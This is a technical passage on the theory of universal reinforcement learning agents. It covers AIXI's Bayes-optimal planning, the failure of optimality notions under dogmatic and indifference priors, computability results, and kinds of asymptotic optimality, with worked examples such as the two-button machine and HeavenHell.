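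The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, the next 459 steps always carry 99% of it. With $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, the horizon grows with the agent's age. After 1,000 steps, roughly the next 99,000 carry 99% of the remaining weight.

Hutter (2003) shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that, without discounting or a fixed end, an agent can put off reward forever. Suppose $s$ consecutive days of work entitle an agent to $s^2$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 and then taking 100 off. If its life has no end, another day of work always increases the holiday it can take later, so even an agent that knows the environment never stops working and never receives any reward.

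### AIXI

If the agent does not know the environment, it can average over candidates as a predictor does. The mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

is itself an environment, and a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the value in it. *AIXI* is Hutter's name for this agent when the class contains all lower semicomputable environments and the weights are $2^{-K(\nu)}$. If the agent plans up to step $m$, its next action is

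$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\right)\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The calculation starts at the last step and works backward. Each sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, and each maximum is taken over the possible actions, given everything the agent will have seen by then. The formula therefore includes the benefit of future learning, and AIXI will accept a lower reward now if it expects the information it gains to increase later rewards by more than it gives up.

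The weights change after each percept as they do in prediction, and the agent's actions are not evidence for or against any environment. Hutter points out that the convergence proof still works, because it takes the actions as given. Along the history that actually occurs, the sum of the expected squared errors in the predicted percepts is finite for any computable environment. In prediction, a finite sum was enough to bound the number of errors.

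### The value of untried actions

Once we fix a policy, it generates histories together with the environment in the same way that a source generates a sequence. Dominance therefore holds again, and Leike uses it to prove *on-policy convergence*. For every policy $\pi$ and every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability one, if the agent follows $\pi$. The proof uses the fact that dominance makes the forecasts of the entire future converge, not just those of the next percept. The discounted rewards, rescaled, lie between 0 and 1, so the two values cannot differ by more than the two distributions over futures do. (If one replaces $\xi$ by the speed prior $S_{Kt}$, the theorem covers only environments estimable in polynomial time. The effective horizon must also stay bounded, and the difference goes to zero only on average over time.)

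The theorem guarantees only that the agent learns the value of what it does.

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the left one always pays 0.5. In one environment the right button always pays 1, and in another it always pays 0. The agent gives the favorable environment a weight of 0.005 and discounts geometrically with $\gamma=0.99$. If it tries the right button once and then keeps to the better one, the expected value is

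$$0.005\times1+0.995\times0.99\times0.5\approx0.4975.$$

Always pressing the left button is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses the right one. It expects 0.5 each time and receives 0.5, so its predictions are perfect. The weights never change, because both environments give the same reward for the left button. If the favorable environment is the true one, the agent loses half of the available reward forever. If that environment had started with a weight of 0.02, the agent would have pressed the right button on the first step and learned which environment it was in.

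A predictor can tell from each observation how well every possible guess would have done. Someone who carries an umbrella still sees whether it rains, and can work out how they would have fared with sunglasses instead. A learner whose actions affect what it observes may not find out what its other actions would have led to.

Hutter therefore looks for an extra condition under which convergence on the actions taken would be enough. He calls an environment *uniform* if the mixture's error about any alternative action is at most a constant times its error about the action the agent takes. In uniform environments with a bounded horizon, the agent's wrong decisions become rare when weighted by how much reward they lose. The two-button machine is not uniform, because the error is zero for the left button but not for the right. Hutter concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform either.

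Even an agent that tries everything may learn much more slowly than a predictor. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of $N$ actions gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Each failure rules out only one candidate environment, so whatever order the agent chooses, there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times. With $N=2^{20}$ equally weighted candidates, that is 1,048,575 failures, while a predictor with as many deterministic candidates makes at most 20 errors. The number of failures can thus grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$, even though the agent can correct its mistake at any time.

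### A mistake that lasts

Hutter's "HeavenHell" example shows the effect of irreversible actions with two environments. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first choice matters.

| First action | Every reward in environment A | Every reward in environment B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The informed agent receives a total reward of $m$ over $m$ steps in either environment. An agent that does not know which environment it faces has to choose before it has any information. If it chooses 0, its regret is $m$ in environment B, and if it chooses 1, its regret is $m$ in environment A. If it chooses at random, taking 1 with probability $p$, its expected regret is $pm$ in A and $(1-p)m$ in B, which is still at least $m/2$ in one of them.

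The corresponding prediction problem is trivial. Suppose one source prints only zeros, the other prints only ones, and each has a weight of one half. The first symbol reveals the source, so the predictor makes at most one error. The agent's first reward likewise reduces one environment's weight to zero, and the agent predicts every later reward correctly. In the bad case, those rewards are all 0 and no action can raise them.

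A *trap* is a part of an environment from which an agent can never recover lost reward. Because traps exist, no general bound like those for prediction can hold for agents. The prediction bounds limit the regret using only the source's weight and the informed predictor's loss. In Hutter's example, the weight is one half and the informed agent loses nothing, but the regret grows by one at every step. Hutter does not count this against AIXI, since the argument applies to every agent. A guarantee for agents therefore needs either a smaller class of environments, such as one in which agents can recover from mistakes, or a weaker standard.

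One weaker standard that Hutter suggests compares AIXI's choice at each step with what the informed agent would do after the same history. The wrong first action then counts as one wrong decision, not as $m$ lost rewards. Hutter considers this fairer, since AIXI had too little information to choose correctly. But this standard doesn't measure the damage caused by the wrong action. After a bad first choice, all actions are equally useless, so none of AIXI's later choices count as errors.

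### When does acting reduce to prediction?

Sequence prediction is a special case of the agent's problem. The agent acts by guessing the next symbol, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Hutter calls such environments *passive* because the guesses don't affect the sequence. An informed agent in a passive environment always guesses the most probable symbol, however far ahead it plans.

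*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* notes that AIXI's policy reduces to Solomonoff's predictor if the environment class contains only passive environments. But AIXI's class contains all lower semicomputable environments, including some in which a deliberately wrong guess brings higher rewards later. In a prediction task, AIXI therefore has to learn that its guesses have no such effect. It also has to learn what the rewards mean. If the sequence is binary, guessing 0 and being wrong and guessing 1 and being right both mean that the next bit was 1, but AIXI's mixture does not treat the two as equivalent.

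The easiest case to analyze is a horizon of one step, where AIXI maximizes only the next reward, so a wrong guess is never worth making for the sake of later rewards. Hutter shows that AIXI then makes finitely many errors on any computable deterministic sequence, but his bound on their number is weak. To derive the bound, let $w$ be the weight of the true environment, and consider the probability that the mixture assigns to all the percepts so far.

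1. The true environment has predicted every percept with certainty, and it gives the correct guess a reward of 1. The mixture therefore gives the percepts so far, followed by a reward of 1 for the correct guess, a probability of at least $w$.
2. AIXI chooses the guess for which this probability is highest, so it is at least $w$ for a wrong guess too.
3. When the wrong guess receives a reward of 0, the mixture's probability for the percepts falls by at least $w$.

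The total weight of the environments consistent with the history starts at no more than one, and each error removes at least $w$, the weight of the true environment, so AIXI makes at most $1/w$ errors. For a weight of $2^{-20}$ that is about a million, compared with 20 for Solomonoff's predictor. A predictor's probabilities for the two symbols cannot add up to more than one, so each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. AIXI's probabilities of success for its two actions can both be tiny, so an error may remove very little weight.

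The example with $N$ actions shows that a limit of this size can be real in other tasks. For prediction, Hutter suspects that it is only a weakness of the proof. He could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than a constant times the sequence's complexity, and he expects a bound of that order to hold. He also suggested making weak bounds useful by replacing $K(\mu)$ with the complexity of the environment given the data, which is small once the data contain most of the information about the environment. But *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* reports that a property needed for this replacement does not hold as hoped, and calls for a way to rescue it.

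A one-step horizon is useless for most other tasks, and a universal agent should not need a different horizon for each task. With a longer horizon, AIXI may deliberately guess wrong to test whether doing so has later benefits, and no one has proved a limit on how often it would do this. Hutter left this case open in 2003, and in 2009 he still listed as unknown whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's scheme.

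### What if the environment stops?

AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so after some histories its probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one. Normalizing them doesn't change a predictor's guesses, but an agent's best action can depend on how one treats the missing probability.

The usual reading is that the interaction may end, which one can think of as the agent's death. Definitions differ on which rewards then count. Hutter's older definition, like the formula for AIXI above, counts rewards only in histories that last until the horizon, or forever if the horizon is infinite. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives an example where this goes wrong. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever without further rewards. Under the older definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward because the 1 doesn't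 count. A *recursive* definition counts every reward the agent receives before the end, so the agent chooses the 1.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that the missing probability may instead represent ignorance. Many programs in the mixture stop making predictions, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of death. On their reading, the mixture stands for a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The value of a policy is then its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

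In their "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability one half, and otherwise the environment stops. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If stopping means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. If stopping means ignorance of what follows, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, which makes it better than always choosing action 1.

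Subtracting 1 from every reward gives action 1 a value of 0 and action 2 a value of 1/3 under both readings. This uniform shift has therefore changed the best action under the death reading, which cannot happen in an environment that never stops. If all rewards are negative, an agent that adopts the death reading does best by ending the interaction.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the readings always give the same value if no reward is negative and a reward of 0 is possible, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as no continuation. AIXI's usual rewards meet these conditions, so the new reading leaves AIXI's recursive value unchanged and matters only for other reward scales or goals. The new reading also does not settle how the agent should respond to ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that it does not justify assuming the worst, and that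 a well-founded way of normalizing might be better.

### Ties and the computability of AIXI

On-policy convergence gives a short proof that no program computes AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* assumes that such a program exists and builds an environment that runs it. The environment pays 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. It is computable, so it has some weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI follows its own policy and always receives 0, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value must approach 0. But this environment has predicted every percept correctly and keeps at least its initial weight, so the estimated value of deviating never falls below $w$. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The proof works for every reference machine.

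The recursive value is limit computable, so a program can produce estimates of each action's value that converge to the correct value. If one action is strictly best, its estimate eventually stays above the others and the program settles on AIXI's choice. If two actions tie for best, the program may switch between them forever. Either action would be equally good, but the program cannot tell a tie from a difference too small to show in its estimates so far. A predictor that must name the most probable symbol can have the same problem, even though its probabilities are limit computable.

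The problem disappears if the agent accepts a small loss. It can keep its provisional choice until another action's estimate is better by some fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, every switch is a real improvement of at least a certain size, so the agent switches only finitely many times. If the margins shrink quickly enough from one time step to the next, the total loss in value stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$.

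The table shows the known upper limits on difficulty for an infinite horizon with a computable discount. Levels refer to the arithmetical hierarchy.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent, environment never stops | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward received | one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that last forever | two levels above limit computable | one level above limit computable |

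Near-optimal action is incomputable because of the mixture over unknown environments, not because the agent must plan far ahead. The first row shows that an informed agent only has to plan to its effective horizon, since rewards beyond it hardly matter.

*On the Computability of AIXI* states that AIXI is not limit computable, but proves this only for the older definition of value, in the last row, with specially constructed reference machines. In that setting, even near-optimal versions are not limit computable. For the recursive definition, the paper's lower bounds do not rule out that exact AIXI is limit computable. Near-optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable for every reference machine.

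Limit computability is also less useful to an agent than to a predictor. If a provisional forecast is wrong, the predictor makes an error and continues with better information. An agent that acts on a provisional answer may already have entered a trap by the time the program corrects the answer.

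## Why do the optimality notions of prediction lose their force for agents?

Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality are weak requirements for a predictor, but a universal predictor also has a regret bound, which limits the damage a poor prior can do. For agents, which have no such bound, Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal and that a Bayes-optimal agent can behave in almost any way, depending on its reference machine. They conclude that every known optimality property of AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of reference machine.

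### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Like a universal predictor, AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in a class that contains every computable environment, every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

To prove this, Leike and Hutter take an arbitrary policy $\pi$ and a rival that has a higher value than $\pi$ in some environment. Since their values differ, there is a history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. Let $k$ be the step at which this happens. The proof then constructs an environment with these rules:

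1. Before step $k$, output the percepts of that history, whatever the agent does.
2. If the action at step $k$ is the one that $\pi$ chooses, give a reward of 1 at every step from then on.
3. If it is any other action, give a reward of 0 at every step from then on.

Both policies receive the same rewards before step $k$. From then on, $\pi$ receives the highest possible reward at every step and the rival receives no reward, so the value of $\pi$ is higher by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that remains at step $k$. If $\gamma_t=0.99^t$ and the policies first differ at step 101, this share is 0.37. The rival is therefore worse than $\pi$ in this environment. The same construction works against any rival, so $\pi$ is Pareto optimal.

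The new environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes than the class of all computable environments.

Every policy is Pareto optimal, including the one that minimizes expected reward under AIXI's own mixture. Hutter had described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. That remains true, but because every policy meets the condition, it gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

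### The dogmatic prior

AIXI is Bayes optimal by definition, but its performance in the true environment depends on the mixture. Leike and Hutter show that some universal mixtures make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy.

Their construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$ and any universal mixture $\xi$. It adds a *penalty environment* $\nu$. As long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the first departure on, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. For a small number $\varepsilon>0$, the new mixture is

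$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every candidate keeps a positive weight, $\varepsilon/2$ times its original weight. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior *dogmatic*, because it makes the agent follow $\pi$ as if $\pi$ were an ideology.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give every percept the same probability, so the usual rule for updating weights leaves their relative weights unchanged. The share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The table compares the two choices for $\varepsilon=0.01$, where $V$ is the value that $\xi$ assigns to following $\pi$ after the history so far.

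| Component | Share of the weight | Value of following $\pi$ | Value of departing from $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty environment $\nu$ | 0.9901 | $V$ | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture $\xi$ | 0.0099 | $V$ | at most 1 |
| New mixture $\xi'$ | 1 | $V$ | at most 0.0099 |

If $V$ is greater than 0.01, following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.01, while departing is worth at most 0.0099 however good the alternatives are. The action that $\pi$ chooses is therefore the only optimal one. The agent has a reason to depart only when it expects almost nothing from $\pi$.

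The new mixture in effect contains two versions of each candidate environment. One is the original. The other has 100 times the weight, and in it any departure from $\pi$ ends all reward. An agent that follows $\pi$ can learn which candidate it faces, but both versions fit its observations equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at 100 to 1.

The construction can make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ almost perfectly. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the discounted weight. Under $\xi$, $\pi$ has a positive value after each of the finitely many histories of at most that length, so some $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all these values. With this $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$ for 459 steps whatever happens, and its value differs from that of $\pi$ by at most 0.01 in every environment, even an incomputable one. The required $\varepsilon$ may be extremely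 small, because it has to work even after histories where $\pi$ has a very low value under $\xi$.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy $\pi$ need not be computable, since a finite table can store all of its actions. Every policy is then the only optimal behavior under some universal mixture, on all the histories that the policy can produce.

### What seven bits cost a predictor and an agent

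The dogmatic prior for $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires only a small change of reference machine. According to Leike and Hutter, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits here. For example, a machine could read seven bits, then run the ordinary machine if all are zero and the penalty environment otherwise. The ordinary mixture then has a prior weight of 1/128, or about 0.008.

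Such a change hardly matters for a predictor. Seven extra bits add $7\ln2$, or about 4.9, to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. On a deterministic source of weight $2^{-20}$, the limit on errors rises from 20 to 27. For the coin that shows heads with probability 0.7, the direct count of extra errors rises from about 69 to about 94, regardless of the number of tosses.

An agent may keep losing reward forever. Take the two-button machine from the earlier example, where the left button always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button in fact always gives 1. Suppose the dogmatic prior is built for the policy of always pressing the left button. The agent never tries the right button as long as the policy's value under $\xi$ stays above 0.01. By on-policy convergence, this value approaches 0.5 as the rewards come in, which is far above the threshold. The agent loses half of the available reward at every step, for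 a total of 5,000 after 10,000 steps.

The estimate might start below 0.01, before the agent has received many rewards, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ rules this out. Suppose the true environment has a weight of $2^{-20}$ in $\xi$. It assigns probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so its weight never falls, and the estimated value of pressing left never falls below $2^{-21}$. With $\varepsilon=2^{-22}$, the agent always presses left. This requires a machine that needs 22 extra bits, and a predictor using that machine would make at most 22 more errors.

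The invariance theorem still holds for program lengths, and so for the weights of the environments. It also still applies to the agent's forecasts: changing the machine adds at most 4.9 to the bound on their total error. The forecasts soon become nearly perfect, but they are about the left button. No invariance theorem can limit AIXI's total loss of reward by an amount that depends only on how many bits one machine needs to run the other.

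A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so its guesses cannot keep a wrong hypothesis from being tested. Even a false hypothesis with 127/128 of the weight loses that advantage after a few clearly wrong predictions. The penalty environment is just as easy to refute, since a single press of the right button would bring a reward of 1 where it predicts 0. The agent never presses it, because under its mixture the expected loss from trying exceeds the expected gain.

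### Failures in simple tasks

Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI succeeds at least in simpler tasks, such as predicting a sequence. They find that it may fail without further assumptions about the machine. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a policy predicts only every third bit correctly. Under a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while an agent that guesses at random gets about half right.

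Suppose the sequence consists only of zeros and the protected policy repeats the guesses 1, 1, 0. The agent soon learns that every guess of 1 brings a reward of 0, so it correctly predicts its own failures. But following the policy is worth about 1/3, while correcting a single guess is worth at most 0.0099, because the penalty environment still has a share of 0.99. The agent therefore keeps making guesses it expects to be wrong.

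This failure disappears if the agent maximizes only the next reward, because penalties in the distant future then have no effect on its choice. When the protected policy guesses 1, following it has an expected reward of almost zero. Guessing 0 has an expected reward of nearly 0.0099, because that guess is probably right under the ordinary mixture. The agent therefore guesses 0 and receives a reward of 1, which rules out the penalty environment. This agrees with Hutter's bound on AIXI's errors when its horizon is one step.

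The same problem arises in two standard kinds of reinforcement learning environment. In a *bandit*, the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives rewards according to its own fixed probabilities. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with nonzero expected reward. In a *Markov decision process*, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Here the prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some expected reward.

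The problem also arises for classes smaller than AIXI's. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can mislead any Bayesian agent whose candidate environments react to its actions, if the weights can be chosen freely. They name one important exception, the class of all *ergodic* Markov decision processes (those in which the agent can always get back to any state), combined with an effective horizon that grows without limit. The Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class, because these environments cannot impose a permanent penalty and the growing horizon gives the agent more and more time to benefit from what it learns by experimenting.

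### The indifference prior

The second bad prior, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy optimal at once. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter define a new machine $U'$ from an ordinary machine $U$:

$$U'(s\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\oplus s_{1:t}).$$

The machine first reads an $m$-bit string $s$ and then a program $p$. It runs $p$ on the agent's actions, but swaps the two actions at every step where $s$ has a 1 (the operation $\oplus$). All strings $s$ have the same length and therefore the same weight.

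On the two-button machine, this is like tossing a fair coin before each step to decide whether to swap the wires behind the buttons. The agent may find out afterward that the right-hand button was the good one this time, but it learns nothing about the next step. The probabilities of the first $m$ percepts, averaged over all $s$, don't depend on the actions. Every policy therefore has the same value under the mixture, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, we shift through the list of actions instead of exchanging two.

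The indifference prior is a weaker objection to optimality notions for agents than the dogmatic prior, although it looks more extreme. Its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run an ordinary program, where $m$ is also the agent's lifetime in steps. As Leike and Hutter acknowledge, a predictor does no better with $m$ extra bits, because its error bound then allows all of its first $m$ guesses to be wrong. The problem also ends if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps on the same machine. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, can mislead an agent indefinitely with a fixed number of extra bits.

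### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In Leike and Hutter's version, the score of a policy is its average value over all candidate environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi,$$

where the values are those at the start, before the agent has acted. AIXI has the highest possible score, provided that the measure and the agent use the same mixture. For agents, having the highest score is the same thing as balanced Pareto optimality.

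All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. The class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, so no policy can fail in every environment or succeed in every one. The policy that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns one task into the other.

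If the agent and the measure use different machines, the score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter prove three results of this kind:

- AIXI can score close to the minimum. The policy that minimizes expected reward is incomputable, but a table of its first few hundred actions gives a computable policy with nearly the same score. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy follows it.
- For any given AIXI, some measure rates it near 0. One constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight in the measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
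- Any computable policy can be nearly the most intelligent one. A dogmatic prior for doing nothing makes AIXI do nothing for as long as the discounted rewards matter, so under that measure doing nothing has almost the highest score.

The second result depends on only one fact about AIXI, its first action, and again uses a measure that takes 7 bits to specify. Leike concludes in his thesis that Legg–Hutter intelligence and balanced Pareto optimality are "entirely subjective", which is accurate as a statement about arbitrary machines.

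### Are the bad machines unnatural?

The most obvious defense of AIXI is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that both should count as unnatural. The machine for the indifference prior has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and the other has a particular policy built in. Their results show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that AIXI performs badly on an ordinary one.

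It is hard to say what makes a machine ordinary. One proposal, which goes back to Hutter, requires a short interpreter for the new machine on an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short interpreter for the reference machine on the new one, but object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Their own figures suggest a stronger objection, that the dogmatic machine can pass the test. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter's length is, up to a constant, the length of a description of the ordinary machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ is a simple rule, such as always choosing the first action, this description is also short. The test excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior needs $m$ bits. It would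 exclude a dogmatic machine only if the policy were complicated or $\varepsilon$ were very small.

Bad machines also limit what anyone can prove about good ones. A theorem that holds for AIXI on every universal machine holds on the dogmatic ones too, so it cannot guarantee success on the two-button machine. A stronger guarantee must rely on a property that ordinary machines have and dogmatic ones lack. Müller searched for a natural machine, which might have supplied such a property, but did not find one.

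### Is AIXI optimal by construction?

A Bayesian may reply that dependence on the prior is not a defect. If an agent gives 99% of its weight to environments where a departure means permanent ruin, trying the other button would be reckless. On this view, AIXI acts optimally given its beliefs, and any fault is in the beliefs.

In 2003, Hutter similarly suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction. He compared it with the traditional Bayesian treatment of bandits, which puts a uniform prior on each arm's unknown probability and maximizes expected reward. People widely regard the exact solution as optimal, although there are reasonable alternatives. AIXI does the same with $2^{-K(\nu)}$ in place of the uniform prior. Hutter added that, on this view, theorems comparing AIXI with an informed agent would show how much harder the task becomes when the environment is unknown, rather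 than prove that AIXI is optimal.

This defense is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. The same paper presents AIXI as free of parameters and as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If optimality is relative to a prior, then the prior is a parameter, and an agent with a dogmatic prior is biased. Calling a policy optimal also conveys very little by itself, since with a finite lifetime every policy is optimal for some universal machine. In the bandit example, a uniform prior is at least a definite and familiar choice, but there is no comparable convention for choosing AIXI's universal machine.

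In 2003, Hutter hoped that AIXI would be more than optimal by construction. He called a model universal if it does not depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal model is universally optimal if no program can do so in significantly fewer steps. He presented his main claim, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal," as an expectation that needed proof. He also wrote that the model depends "slightly" on the choice of universal machine.

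For some machines this expectation is false. A program that tries both buttons once and then keeps to the better one solves the two-button machine in three steps, while AIXI with a dogmatic prior never solves it. Hutter also claimed that AIXI's share of wrong decisions tends to zero in every environment of relevance, a qualification meant to allow exceptions for strange environments. The two-button machine is an ordinary environment, and AIXI fails in it because the reference machine is strange, a case for which Hutter made no exception.

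### How Hutter and his co-authors responded

Hutter co-authored the 2015 results, so the correction is partly his own. "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" says that these results undermine all existing optimality properties of AIXI. It calls AIXI a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine, but says AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for artificial intelligence.

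Hutter's later collaborators make similar concessions but keep most of the earlier language. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis supervised by Hutter, Catt (2022) calls Pareto optimality too weak to be useful. The introductory chapter, adapted from a draft textbook written with Hutter, says that some of AIXI's desirable properties are either trivial or highly dependent on the prior. Yet it also describes Bayes optimality as "arguably a sensible choice" and AIXI as the theoretically most intelligent agent.

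One claim in that chapter is stronger than the theorems justify. Catt writes that if an environment in AIXI's class has an optimal agent, AIXI will eventually act as well as that agent. Every environment in the class has an optimal policy, so this would mean AIXI always learns to act optimally. The two-button machine is a counterexample for dogmatic priors. The chapter later cites Laurent Orseau's result that AIXI, with its fixed prior, cannot converge to optimal behavior in all computable environments.

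The claim resembles a theorem of Hutter's, but the theorem has a more demanding condition. Hutter proved that if a single policy approaches the optimal average reward in every environment of a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too. No such policy exists for the class of all computable environments, as the HeavenHell example shows, so the theorem does not apply to that class.

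The summary of *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still describes AIXI as an optimal agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments, and as "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". A summary can be less precise than a theorem, but without any condition on the machine or the environment, the first description conflicts with what Hutter had proved nine years earlier. The second is easier to defend if it refers to the method of planning under a universal mixture. It cannot refer to a particular standard of behavior, because two AIXIs with different machines may act in completely different ways.

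Both Catt and the 2015 paper attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. Discounting forces an agent to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little and relies mostly on its prior. If the prior discourages exploration, the agent never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

Catt mentions two remedies, additional exploration and a "good" initial history. A good initial history would work on the two-button machine, where a teacher could rule out the penalty environment by pressing the right button once on the agent's behalf. But in another penalty environment, departures could be penalized only after the first 1,000 steps. An initial history of 1,000 steps, however instructive, would leave that environment's weight unchanged. To be safe against every such prior, an agent has to keep exploring for as long as it acts, even when exploration lowers its expected reward under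 its own mixture, and it is then no longer Bayes optimal.

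## What can a learning agent achieve, and which goals conflict?

An agent that never stops exploring can learn to act optimally in every computable environment, whatever positive weights its prior assigns. But it must give up Bayes optimality to do so, and it will almost certainly eventually fall into any trap that stays within reach. These goals are compatible if the environment lets the agent repair its mistakes, and having a mentor do the exploring removes part of the conflict.

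### Three kinds of convergence

Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy can reach in the environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. The gap

$$g_t=V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

is the value that the agent loses from step $t$ on by following its own policy $\pi$. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* in a class if this gap vanishes in every environment of the class. The term has three versions:

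- *Strong*: $g_t\to0$ with probability one.
- *Weak*: the average $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}g_k\to0$ with probability one.
- *In mean*: the expected gap $\mathbf{E}[g_t]\to0$.

The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose the gap is 1/2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero otherwise. Only ten of the first thousand steps have a gap, and the average tends to zero, so the policy is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in mean, because the expected gap keeps returning to 1/2. Now suppose the gap is 1 from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}$ with probability $1/n$, independently for each $n$, and zero otherwise. The expected gap tends to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the probabilities $1/n$ have an infinite sum, so bad stretches keep occurring. Each one raises the average gap to at least about 1/2, so the policy is not weakly optimal.

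None of these definitions depends on a prior, and Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only known nontrivial criterion for general reinforcement learning with this property. However, it is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. In the HeavenHell example, an agent that takes the wrong first action never receives any reward, but no other policy would receive any from there either, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as strongly optimal.

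### Why the strong version looked impossible

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, so the value of a strongly optimal policy must approach 1/2. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, the agent's value at the start of a run of 29 downs is at most 0.374. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$.

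The second environment is the same until step $T$. After that, once the agent has pressed down 29 times in a row, every further down earns a reward of 1. The agent never completes such a run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and never gets more than 1/2. Always pressing down would be worth about 0.75.

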